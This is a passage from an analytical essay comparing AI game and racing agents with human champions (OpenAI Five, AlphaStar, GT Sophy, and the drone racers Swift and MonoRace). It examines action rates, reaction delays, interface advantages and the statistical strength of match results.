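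The ban on illusions, which are fake copies of a hero, shows how hard it can be to say whom a rule favours. Merlini, another of the players, thought it helped the bots because they never had to guess which hero was real. The players had assumed that OpenAI was hiding a weakness, but they later learned it was worried that the bots would control several units at once with a precision no person could match. Berner and colleagues give a third reason, that leaving these items out avoided extra engineering.

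OpenAI replied to critics that the bots' strength came "more from teamwork and coordination than reflexes". Blitz, a professional commentator who played against them, also singled out their teamwork. OpenAI added that people had learned from the 2017 bot and adapted to it, which they could not have done if its success had depended entirely on speed. It said it used game data because it wanted to study planning, not vision, and because drawing every frame during training would have multiplied the computation needed. Berner and colleagues conclude that the differences did not introduce "significant bias" into comparisons with people.

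They had no experiment to support that conclusion. The teamwork argument is also weaker than it sounds, because coordination depends partly on the interface. Five players can attack together much more easily when each knows exactly where the others are and which of their spells are ready. Irpan (2019) thought the reaction times looked more believable by the time of the OG match, but nobody had measured how much worse the agents would play without their view of the whole map.

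### What thousands of public games exposed

OpenAI Five's win over OG made it the first AI to beat the world champions in an esport (OpenAI, 2019). OG had won The International in 2018, though Irpan noted that one ranking put the team only about 11th in the world by the time of the match. He did not think this mattered much, because he expected that OpenAI Five could beat the higher-ranked teams with more training.

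A 2–0 score is weak evidence by itself, because a given side would win 2–0 a quarter of the time if the teams were equally strong. The private matches make the evidence much stronger. If the bots had had an even chance in each game, they would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning all 12 games from October 2018 to April 2019.

A system can win many games in a row and still have a weakness that only some opponents know how to exploit. If a share *p* of games would expose the weakness, and the games are independent, the chance of missing it in *n* games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a weakness that shows up in 2% of games, that chance is 96% in a two-game match and 13% in 100 games. Opponents in a short match also have little time to experiment. If they are surprised by a loss in the first of two games, they have only one more game to work out what happened.

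OpenAI had already seen this in 2017, when the version of its one-against-one bot that had beaten Arteezy 10–0 lost 2–1 to Sumail the next day. OpenAI then let visitors to The International play the bot more than 1,000 times and try to beat it by any means, and they found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player lured newly arrived creeps into chasing them around the map, until dozens were following and the bot's tower fell without a normal fight. In another, a player bought two cheap items to become faster than the bot and get an early kill. The third took great skill, because the player had to land several hits with one spell in the opening moments. The first two relied on situations the bot had rarely or never met in self-play, and its 67 ms reactions didn't help against them.

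The public trial of OpenAI Five, called Arena, was much larger. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unfamiliar play could consistently beat the system. Over four days in April 2019, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and the bots won 99.4% of them. The total includes 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, sometimes straight after a bad draft. Without these games the win rate is still 99.0%, but most of the opponents were far weaker than OG.

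Only 29 teams won any of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, and Canaan and colleagues report that one team won ten in a row, about a quarter of all the human victories. If each game had carried the same 0.6% chance of a loss, ten straight losses to one team would have been practically impossible. That team had almost certainly found a way of playing that worked repeatedly, which neither OG nor the earlier professional teams had managed in 12 games.

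## AlphaStar at StarCraft II: action rate and the camera (2018–2019)

DeepMind, Google's AI company, examined how much AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, gained from seeing the whole map at once, which OpenAI never measured for its Dota 2 agents. In December 2018, AlphaStar agents that saw the whole map won all ten of their games against two professional players. In January 2019, an agent that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, lost its only game. The camera was not the only change, but many observers took the loss as a sign that the earlier wins had come from the interface.

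### The game and its camera

Each player in StarCraft II commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own buildings and units. Workers gather resources, and the player spends them on buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games usually last about ten minutes. Players distinguish macro, which is running the economy and producing units, from micro, which is controlling individual units in a fight. Good micro can let a small army beat a larger one, for example by pulling each damaged unit back just before it dies.

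The screen shows one part of the map in detail and the whole map as a small overview in the corner. To look closely at another place, a player has to move the camera there. As in Dota 2, the fog of war also hides any enemy that the player's own units cannot see. Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar's December agents were limited by the fog but not by the camera, so they never had to choose where to look or use actions to move the camera.

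### Ten wins and a loss

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, and then its agents improved by playing one another in a league. On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario Wünsch (TLO) 5–0. TLO is a Zerg specialist but played as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar could play or face at the time. A week later AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, 5–0. DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa played the camera agent live the same day.

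The match format made it harder for the two players to adapt. DeepMind used a different agent in each of the 11 games, so a weakness they found in one game might be missing from the next.

DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that the agents that played in December 2018 received a list of visible units and their properties from the game software and gave orders directly, without aiming a mouse. They responded after 350 ms on average and averaged 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, whose key settings inflated his count. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and not through its click rate, reaction times or view of the map. Five days later, it clarified that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

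### Why average action rate misleads

Korzekwa (2019) gave the most careful analysis of those bursts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. He worked at AI Impacts, which studies the pace of AI progress, and used the replay files, which record every command. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. MaNa's peak over five seconds was also higher, at 615 APM to AlphaStar's 495.

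The peaks came from different activities. MaNa reached his early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either an order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game. It moved units around the edges of MaNa's base, concentrated fire on his weakest units and lifted others off the ground with a special ability, while giving a few orders at its own base.

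An average can hide differences between players, as an invented example with similar numbers shows. Suppose a person and a program play a ten-minute game that includes one minute of fighting. A fifth of the person's commands in fights are repeats or mistakes, and none of the program's are.

| | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the game | 270 APM | 180 APM |
| Total actions | 2,700 | 1,800 |
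| Rate outside fights | 267 APM | 144 APM |
| Actions in fights | 300 | 500 |
| Useful actions in fights | 240 | 500 |

The program is a third slower on average but gives more than twice as many useful orders in the minute that matters most.

DeepMind had capped the December agents at 600 APM over any five seconds, or 50 actions, but this still allowed faster bursts. An agent that used all 50 actions in two seconds would be acting at 1,500 APM.

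Korzekwa examined 15 replays of professional games to find out how fast people can act in a fight, and recorded the players' fastest five-second stretches in and out of combat.

| Five-second rates | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Most he could confidently credit to a professional in combat | 400–450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
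| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 |

Human players' fastest bursts included many commands that need no aim. In one burst of 600 actions per minute (APM) by Serral, then a top player, about a third of the actions came from holding down a single key to order new units. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM in 14 five-second stretches of combat without repeating commands this way, and it never misclicked.

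Korzekwa's method was rough. He found the players by asking StarCraft fans who was fast, judged by eye what counted as combat, and used software that sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds. But such errors are unlikely to account for a gap between 200–350 actions per minute and nearly 500. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match and that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics supposed.

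Speed alone cannot have been enough for AlphaStar to beat professionals, because earlier StarCraft programs issued tens of thousands of actions per minute and still lost to good amateurs. AlphaStar must have been far better than those programs at choosing when to attack and what to build, and its speed may then have turned even or losing fights against professionals into wins.

### Why the loss with a camera proves little

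The camera agent could see only about one screen's worth of detail at a time and had to use actions to look elsewhere. Korzekwa noticed that it coped less well than the earlier agents with events on opposite sides of the map, and that it split its army less readily. One would expect both changes if the whole-map view had been a big advantage.

But this agent had also trained for only seven days. Korzekwa puts that at half the training of the agents that beat MaNa and about the same as those that beat TLO. In DeepMind's internal games, the agents that later beat MaNa won 94% of the time against the ones that had beaten TLO. The Elo scale, which chess players use to rate one another, converts a win rate into a gap in rating points:

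gap = 400 × log₁₀(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 478 points

A 478-point gap could turn a strong favourite into an underdog. Suppose the agents that beat MaNa each had a 90% chance against him, which would put them 382 points above him. They would then win 5–0 59% of the time. An agent 478 points weaker would be 96 points below him and would win only about 37% of its games against him, even if the camera did not weaken it.

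But DeepMind's figures are evidence against this explanation. It trained two new agents in the same way against the existing league, one with the camera and one without. After seven days the camera agent was almost as strong as the other, and both rated above 7,000 in Match Making Rating (MMR), the game's measure of skill. If the camera agent had been as weak as the agents that beat TLO, it should have rated hundreds of points lower. The camera agent may have learned faster because its league opponents were already strong.

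If DeepMind's ratings were right, neither the camera nor the short training explains the loss very well. But the ratings came from games between agents, and agents that train together can share a weakness. In the live game, MaNa kept threatening the agent's base with units in a flying transport. At one point the agent sent three aircraft after the transport that could not shoot at flying targets. If the earlier agents had the same weakness, MaNa might have beaten them too once he found it. Korzekwa leaned towards the camera and the lack of training as the main causes, but he thought this possibility was hard to dismiss.

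A single game is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, since even a 90% favourite loses one game in ten. A much better test would have been a series in which MaNa played two equally trained agents, one with a camera and one without.

The same comparison of two agents was also DeepMind's main support for its claim about decision-making. It is fair evidence that the view of the whole map was not essential in games against other agents. It is not evidence about click rate, because DeepMind changed the camera but not the speed of AlphaStar's bursts.

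### The public ladder version

DeepMind then rebuilt AlphaStar under tighter limits, in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported the results in the journal *Nature*. The new version played all three races and differed from the December agents in several ways:

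- **Camera.** The agent saw full details only of enemy units within its camera view, and moving the camera used up an action.
- **Action rate.** It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds.
- **Delays.** It acted about 110 ms after observing the game. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 ms later, so a surprise could go unnoticed until then. An event at a random moment in a gap of that length waits 185 ms on average, which suggests a typical response time of about 300 ms, or more because some gaps lasted seconds.

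According to DeepMind's October 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, one agent action could combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. The cap of 264 agent actions a minute therefore allowed up to 792 actions per minute (APM) by the game's count.

In practice the agents seem to have stayed well below that. Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 APM in ladder replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, and those peaks did not occur in combat. Vinyals and colleagues report somewhat higher peaks, using a different measure that counts only effective actions. At the 99.9th percentile, AlphaStar's rate was 487 to 655 a minute depending on the race, compared with 671 to 1,259 for human players. AlphaStar's average rate was slightly higher than the human average for every race.

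Like the January comparison, the comparison of peaks is flawed because it does not separate fights from the rest of the game. One human Zerg player reached 4,166 effective actions a minute, or 69 a second, which must have come from a held-down key. The ladder agents were probably about as fast as a professional in fights, but the published peaks are not enough to establish this.

From July 2019, the agents played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed that they might meet an AI. The agents used anonymous accounts so that opponents would not recognize them. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players identified them after noticing three accounts with exactly the same number of games, whose replays showed actions that a person would find extremely hard or impossible. DeepMind then began switching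 accounts regularly to hide the agents again.

| Race | Final version's wins in 30 games | Rating (MMR) | Ranked players it was above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top league, on a European server with about 90,000 ranked players. The agents played very well, but not better than the best people. TLO's rating was about 6,336. By Blizzard's formula, he would have had a 54% chance of beating the Protoss agent and an 81% chance of beating the Zerg agent. A year earlier he had lost 5–0 to agents with fewer limits, although he was not playing his usual race.

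The ladder ratings are also far below the 7,000 that DeepMind had estimated internally in January. The tighter interface limits may explain part of the difference. But the later agents also had a harder task, with three races and four maps instead of one of each, and the January estimate, which was based on games between agents, may have been too high.

Anonymous play also protected the agents somewhat, because opponents who did not know they faced a program could not prepare for its habits. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not directly measure how exploitable the agents were under repeated play. Korzekwa saw signs of such weaknesses in the replays. The suspected agents sometimes shut themselves into their base with their own buildings, and they kept using tactics that were clearly failing. Dave Churchill, who researches StarCraft programs, told Scientific American that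 AlphaStar was "not yet even close" to world champion level.

### What the ablations found

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different action limits, in a simplified setting with one map, one race and less training. They rated each agent over 11,000 games against other agents. On their scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603.

| Limit, as a share of AlphaStar's | Rating |
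|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit, to 11 actions in five seconds, made almost no difference. Even at a tenth of the original limit, about 26 actions a minute, the agent was far stronger than the Elite opponent. These results are the best evidence that the final AlphaStar's strength didn't depend on a high action rate.

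The lower ratings for faster agents surprised the team. An agent with a higher limit can do everything a slower agent can, so the drop must come from what it learned in training. The team suggests that the faster agents spent more of their training refining micro than learning varied strategies.

Speed may still have mattered against MaNa despite these results. The test opponents were programs, which may cope with fast attacks better than people do. The training also penalised agents for departing from human habits, which discouraged even agents with no limit on their action rate from using their full speed. The December agents were an earlier design that DeepMind did not include in this test.

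The team tested the effect of the camera on agents trained only by imitation. The agent without a camera beat the Elite opponent in 96% of games, and the agent with one did so in 87%. Converted to Elo in the same way as before, the gap is about 220 points, less than half of the 478 points that separated the two groups of agents from December. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different agents and opponents. DeepMind's January result suggests that further training closes most of the camera gap, at least in games between agents.

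### What the final version still received as data

Even with a camera, AlphaStar received structured game state rather than screen images. Vinyals and colleagues note that this data included facts that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until it can attack again, and units hidden behind others. The agent still received the owner, type and position of visible enemies outside the camera view.

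AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map in one action, while a person has to drag a box around units or assign them to a key in advance. It also could not hit the wrong key by accident. It could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a person, but it was less accurate than a person inside the view because it chose targets there from a coarse grid.

The team says that the agents did not seem to exploit these extra abilities because they had learned from human play. It cites TLO, who found the new version's control excellent but said that "it doesn't feel superhuman". He also noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places at once. His opinion is informed, but he had advised the project and co-authored the paper, and his comments are impressions, not measurements.

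### Does speed of thought count?

Some StarCraft players think the argument about clicking misses the point. One former semi-professional argues that skill consists mostly of working out the right action very quickly. MaNa peaked at 615 APM, so his fingers can move faster than AlphaStar acted in its decisive fight, but he acts more slowly in a fight because he has to decide what each unit should do. If this is right, an AI that used a real mouse with human-like hands would make most of the same plays. The player compares this to speed chess, where people lose to a program because it calculates faster, not because they move the pieces too slowly.

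MaNa's peak is weak evidence for this because he was pressing familiar keys, not aiming. At 500 APM, a player has 120 ms for each action. Jiang and colleagues measured 80 ms per bit of difficulty, so aiming at a target four times its own width away (three bits) would add 240 ms to a click. Professionals are quicker than those volunteers, and many orders need no precise click, but a human probably could not physically make a long series of accurate clicks at 500 APM.

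The objection is right that thinking time also limits players. A player with perfect aim would still have to notice that a unit was about to die, compare it with the others and choose where to send it. AlphaStar made such decisions many times in a few seconds.

It helps to treat faster thinking as a third kind of advantage, separate from the interface and from decision quality. It doesn't depend on how the program is connected to the game, and it should also help in other tasks with tight deadlines, which precise clicking in a game would not. But because the two sides think at different speeds, a win through faster thinking is poor evidence that the program could find a better plan than a person who had an hour to think.

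Pausing the game would help to separate the two. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark in which language models play video games, pauses StarCraft II while the model chooses its next move, which makes the game easier for the model by removing the time pressure. If a professional could pause in the same way against AlphaStar, the professional's improvement would show how much time pressure had mattered. DeepMind did not report such a test.

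### Playing from the screen alone

No developer appears to have reported a system that beats top StarCraft II players using only the screen image, the condition in the expert survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This is only weak evidence that the task is hard, because DeepMind told Scientific American in 2019 that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge, and no laboratory seems to have run a project of similar size since.

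Recent work with language models has different aims. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The programs from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won 7% of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs.

*JEV-Star* (2026) combines a fast controller with GPT-6 for planning. It won all four of its completed matches against built-in opponents that don't cheat, including two against the strongest of them. The controller alone did not win within 20 minutes of game time. These opponents are far below professional level, since DeepMind rated the Elite one at around gold league, well below Grandmaster. The system also works from structured data, and the paper includes game images only for its readers.

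## Gran Turismo and drone racing: what added delay reveals (2021–2026)

OpenAI slowed its Dota 2 agents without measuring how much the longer delay hurt their play. In 2021 Sony AI came closer to measuring this with Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), a program that drives in the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. Sony AI retrained the program with artificial delays to test whether it would still beat the best human drivers.

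### What GT Sophy received and how it acted

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that GT Sophy received structured data from the game instead of the screen image. The data included the exact coordinates of 60 points along each edge of the track and along the centre line, covering about the next six seconds of driving. It also included the car's own speed and acceleration, the load and slip angle of each tyre, and the position, velocity and acceleration of every nearby car. This covered cars behind GT Sophy, which a person can see only by using the mirrors or turning the view.

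Human players could see some things that GT Sophy could not. Its map left out the kerbs and the surface beyond the track's edge, so it could discover them only by driving on them. Its data also represented each opponent as a single point, while a person can see the whole car.

GT Sophy chose two numbers ten times a second, one for accelerating or braking and one for steering. It could not change gear or adjust the traction control, which expert drivers do. Its rivals' steering wheels and pedals sent 60 updates a second, but Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 for GT Sophy and found no substantial gain above 10. J. Christian Gerdes, an engineer who has worked on full-size automated race cars and refereed the paper, explained that this is because cars are designed for people and mechanically filter out faster inputs. Action rate therefore matters much less in Gran Turismo than in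 StarCraft II.

Reaction latency was a bigger difference. GT Sophy took 23 to 30 ms to receive data and respond, compared with the 200 to 250 ms that Wurman and colleagues quote for professional athletes. It sampled the game only every 100 ms, which added an average delay of 50 ms before it could detect an unexpected event. Its typical reaction time was therefore about 75 ms, still around a third of the human figure.

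### A loss in July and a win in October

On 2 July 2021, three of the world's top drivers each drove alone on a track, trying to beat GT Sophy's time. The format helped them a little by letting them see a "ghost" of GT Sophy's car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
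| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

Some of GT Sophy's advantage was knowledge that people could copy. Jones noticed that she braked later than GT Sophy into the first turn but left it more slowly, and decided to change her approach. Fraga said GT Sophy had found a way through corners that drivers had not realised was possible. After the event, Gallo improved his best time at Maggiore to 114.181 seconds, quicker than the lap that had beaten him. Part of that gain may have come from more practice, but none of it could have come from copying GT Sophy's faster reactions.

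On the same day, four copies of GT Sophy raced as a team against four of the best Japanese drivers. The eight finishers in each race earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the third race, at Sarthe, counted double. GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40–38. At Sarthe the humans finished first, second, fifth and seventh, and won the event 86–70. If the organisers had counted only race wins, GT Sophy would have won the event 2–1.

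Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) gives three reasons for GT Sophy's defeat, none of them slow reactions. One car spun because it switched mid-corner from a program trained for driving alone to one trained for traffic. GT Sophy also drove too cautiously when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a situation it had rarely met in training. On the last lap it braked and let the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka retake second place, because its training opponents had never been good enough to threaten it from behind.

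The team trained a single program for both situations, added the missing scenarios and built stronger practice opponents. In the rematch on 21 October, with the same tracks, cars and drivers, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won 104–52.

GT Sophy received nearly the same data in July and October and still acted ten times a second, so its improvement came mainly from training. It lost in July despite very fast reactions and exact data, so those advantages were not enough to beat these drivers. It is harder to say how much they contributed in October.

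### Laps with a quarter-second delay

A delay ablation holds back each observation for a fixed time before the agent receives it. Wurman and colleagues retrained GT Sophy from scratch with delays of 100, 200 and 250 ms, using the same network design and learning method. Retraining is fairer than adding a delay to the trained agent, because people also learn to drive with their own delay, and a sudden delay would disrupt habits the agent had formed without one.

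All three delayed agents set a superhuman lap time in the only task tested, driving alone at Maggiore. Wurman and colleagues did not report how much slower the delayed agents were, but the loss must have been small. GT Sophy had beaten Gallo there by about a fifth of a second, so losing more than a few tenths of a second on a 114-second lap would have put the delayed agents behind the best human times. This narrow margin also made Maggiore a demanding place to run the test, since GT Sophy's margin was more than a second and a half on both of the other tracks.

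Delay has little effect on performance on an empty track because the corners are always in the same place and the car responds predictably to the controls. An agent can estimate where the car is now from its state 250 ms ago and the control inputs since then. Human drivers do something similar when they start to turn before they reach a corner.

Exact data makes this prediction easier. At 200 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in 250 ms, so a driver who misjudges its direction by one degree will be wrong about its position by about 24 cm. GT Sophy received exact data on its car's direction, even when that data arrived late. The experiment therefore measured how a human-length delay affected a driver with better than human information. The same delay may impair a driver with human eyesight more.

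Other cars make driving less predictable. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed and the one in front unexpectedly brakes at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The driver behind brakes equally hard, but only after a delay of τ seconds. By then the car behind is going 20τ m/s faster than the one in front, and it keeps closing at that rate while both slow down. One second later the gap has shrunk by:

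gap lost = ½ × 20 × τ² + 20 × τ × 1

With a 250 ms delay the gap shrinks by 5.6 metres, and with GT Sophy's typical 75 ms it shrinks by 1.6 metres. The driver with the shorter delay can therefore follow about four metres closer, nearly a car's length, at the same risk. Following closely reduces air resistance, and the driver can use the extra speed to pass. Wurman and colleagues describe a similar situation in training, where a human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy expects, and the race judges penalise GT Sophy if it then hits the car from behind.

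No delayed agent raced against other cars, and the agents that beat the human team in October had no added delay.

### What the referees asked

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*. One anonymous referee prompted the delay experiments by pointing out that making a decision only ten times a second does not slow an agent's reactions, and asking how GT Sophy would perform with a 250 ms delay. The referee also objected that GT Sophy received more information than human players, who usually cannot see every other car.

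In reply, the team added the delay tests and a section on fairness, and acknowledged that GT Sophy "did not race with fabricated latency". They thought that reaction time mattered less in racing than in games that depend on reflexes, but did not know how to measure its effect precisely. They also argued that people's smooth control at 60 updates a second offset GT Sophy's faster reactions. That argument is weak because their own tests had found no substantial gain from acting more than ten times a second, so GT Sophy's lower rate probably did little to offset its advantage in reaction time.

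Another referee asked the team to verify that GT Sophy's data could be derived from the video that people see. The team replied that it had not shown this could be done with the same precision, and that human drivers also have a mental map of the track from many hours of practice. The drivers had known the cars and tracks well before July. Using camera images would have required 10 to 20 times as many consoles, because the game could draw the view from only one car at a time.

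Gerdes, the third referee, was not surprised by GT Sophy's solo laps. His group had earlier matched a champion amateur driver with a real car, using much the same inputs, so he expected a program with no reaction delay and no errors in perception or movement to win. He was more interested in whether GT Sophy had learned to race against others. Its laps were so fast that it needed little skill at passing, since once in front "it just stays out front". He asked the team to separate its passing ability from its inherent advantages, and suggested racing people against an older version that only matched their solo lap times.

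This test would have removed the speed advantage and left the skill of overtaking. The team said it did not run the test because arranging many tests with top drivers was very difficult. Instead, it ran 100 races between two versions of GT Sophy and counted the passes, which occurred all around the Sarthe track. Both versions had the same reactions and data, so the result shows that GT Sophy could pass in many places, but not how it would compare with a person under matched conditions.

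Better evidence came from a corner at Maggiore in July, where two GT Sophy cars passed two humans. The GT Sophy cars took different lines, and neither followed the line that GT Sophy used when alone. Gerdes at first thought the manoeuvre was easy, but after seeing the paths drawn he accepted that GT Sophy had learned to adapt its passing to the situation.

The solo tests support part of the October result. GT Sophy won partly because it was faster on an open track, and at Maggiore it remained faster with a quarter-second delay. Its ability to follow closely, react to another driver's mistake and defend its position may have depended on quick reactions, and nobody tested those skills separately.

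### Driving from camera images

Adding delay does not remove an agent's information advantage, so researchers have to test that advantage separately by changing the agent's inputs. Two studies of solo laps allow such a comparison. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a forerunner of GT Sophy that used measurements from the game beat the fastest human lap in three settings, by 0.04 to 0.62 seconds. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Imamura, Seno and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of these measurements with information extracted from the screen, and its agent drove at the level of expert humans.

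Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, built an agent that used only the view from a camera on its car and quantities that onboard sensors could measure, such as speed. It outperformed the best human drivers in solo laps with several cars and tracks in Gran Turismo 7. Ablations showed that it relied strongly on the images, so it was not just driving from memory.

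The agent did use exact positions during training. The method trains two networks together, one that drives and one that scores each choice. The scoring network can use all the information in the game, but the driving network receives only what is available from the car, and it alone is used in the race. Sony's table-tennis robot Ace later used the same technique.

Racing in traffic from images is harder because the agent has to remember cars that have left its view. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, gave their driving network a memory for this. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the agent consistently finished first against 19 opponents on three tracks, even when it started last. But these opponents were the game's built-in drivers, which are much slower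 than the best people. In the 2020 solo tests, the built-in driver was 7 to 13 seconds a lap slower than the fastest human.

On one of the three tracks, the agent with a camera did better than the original GT Sophy. Sony AI attributes this to the agent seeing which way an opponent's car was pointing, which the original GT Sophy's data left out. Structured game state is therefore not always an advantage, because it contains only what its designers chose to include.

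The 2021 delay tests and the 2024 camera agent are good evidence that an AI can drive a solo lap faster than any person without relying on either quick reactions or an exact map. But they are separate experiments, and the delayed agent still had exact data. A matched test in traffic would require an agent with camera images and a human-length delay to race against top drivers.

### Swift: racing real drones against champions

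Physical vehicles have to measure their surroundings, and having many sensors does not ensure a win. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) describes full-size driverless cars in the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, each with seven cameras, four radars and three laser scanners. At the league's first event, in 2024, the best car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though lap times improved greatly in the second season.

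Small drones reached champion level sooner. In drone racing, pilots steer their aircraft through a series of gates while wearing headsets that show live video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced against three human champions. The first to complete three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise. Like the pilots, Swift controlled its drone by setting the total thrust and the rate of rotation.

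| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge Swift's advantages. Its latency from sensing to action was 40 ms, against an average of 220 ms for expert pilots. At 22 metres a second, close to the top speed on this track, a drone travels about four metres in the extra 180 ms. Swift also carried a motion sensor that measured its acceleration and rotation, while the pilots sat on the ground and could not feel their aircraft move. The pilots had faster cameras, which refreshed 120 times a second compared with Swift's 30.

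The start of the race nearly isolates the effect of faster reactions, since everyone waits for the same sound. Swift took off 120 ms before the human pilots on average. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time, so if both times include the start, the earlier takeoff would account for about a quarter of that margin. Most of the rest came from tight turns, where Swift flew shorter paths. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it planned further ahead than people, who think about one gate in advance. That would mean Swift made better decisions, but a pilot who responds 180 ms later may also need to leave more room in a turn, and the races cannot separate the two explanations. Testing Swift with added delay could have separated them, but the team's controlled experiments varied the sensor noise and the realism of the simulated physics instead.

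The win record is weaker evidence than the lap times. Swift won 15 of 25 races, and if the two sides were equally good, it would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Of its ten losses, four came after colliding with the opponent, four after hitting a gate and two because it was slower. Swift did not know where its opponent was and flew at the same pace whether it was ahead or behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

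### Abu Dhabi: one win and one loss

Swift's creators ran the 2022 races on their own track and used an external motion-tracking system while preparing the drone, though not during races. An independent competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned motion tracking at every stage. Its rules allowed each drone one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025).

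The winner was MonoRace, a system from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, report that it beat three former world champions in a knockout contest, with one race of two laps and 22 gates in each round:

| Round | MonoRace | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Did not finish |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Did not finish |
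| Final | Did not finish | Did not finish |

MonoRace was clearly fast. The pilots it met in the semi-final and final finished four other races in the contest, in 19.71 to 24.07 seconds, though in three of those races their opponent failed to finish, so they had less reason to hurry. But no human completed a race against MonoRace, and it won the final without finishing, so the result depended partly on who crashed first. Another version of the network, which won the event's time trial, had completed five of its seven flights. A drone with that completion rate would finish three races in a row only about 36% of the time.

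The stricter sensor rules did not make the conditions equal. MonoRace kept its motion sensor, and its control network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second. Swift and human pilots send commands through a flight controller, which converts them into motor speeds. Bahnam and colleagues say the direct route has very low latency. MonoRace therefore had less information than Swift but more direct control of the motors.

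The second season ended in January 2026 with a longer match, a best-of-nine final between the pilot MinChan Kim, a world champion, and an AI drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. DroneDJ reports that the score reached four wins each. The drone lost the deciding race after it hit a gate and failed to recover, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama. TII Racing had set the fastest AI lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* describes Kim waiting for the drone to make a mistake.

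A 5–4 score is almost no evidence of which side was better, and Kim's opponent was a different system from MonoRace. Even so, the longer format gave a pilot time to benefit from an AI's crashes, which a single race may not. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) appeared nine months after Kim's win, but its headline refers to MonoRace's victory over the three former champions. A forecaster who records the 2025 result as the date AI overtook drone pilots should also record the 2026 match, because a machine can be faster than every pilot over a clean lap and still lose about half its races.

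## Sony's table-tennis robot Ace: fast senses against stronger arms (2025–2026)

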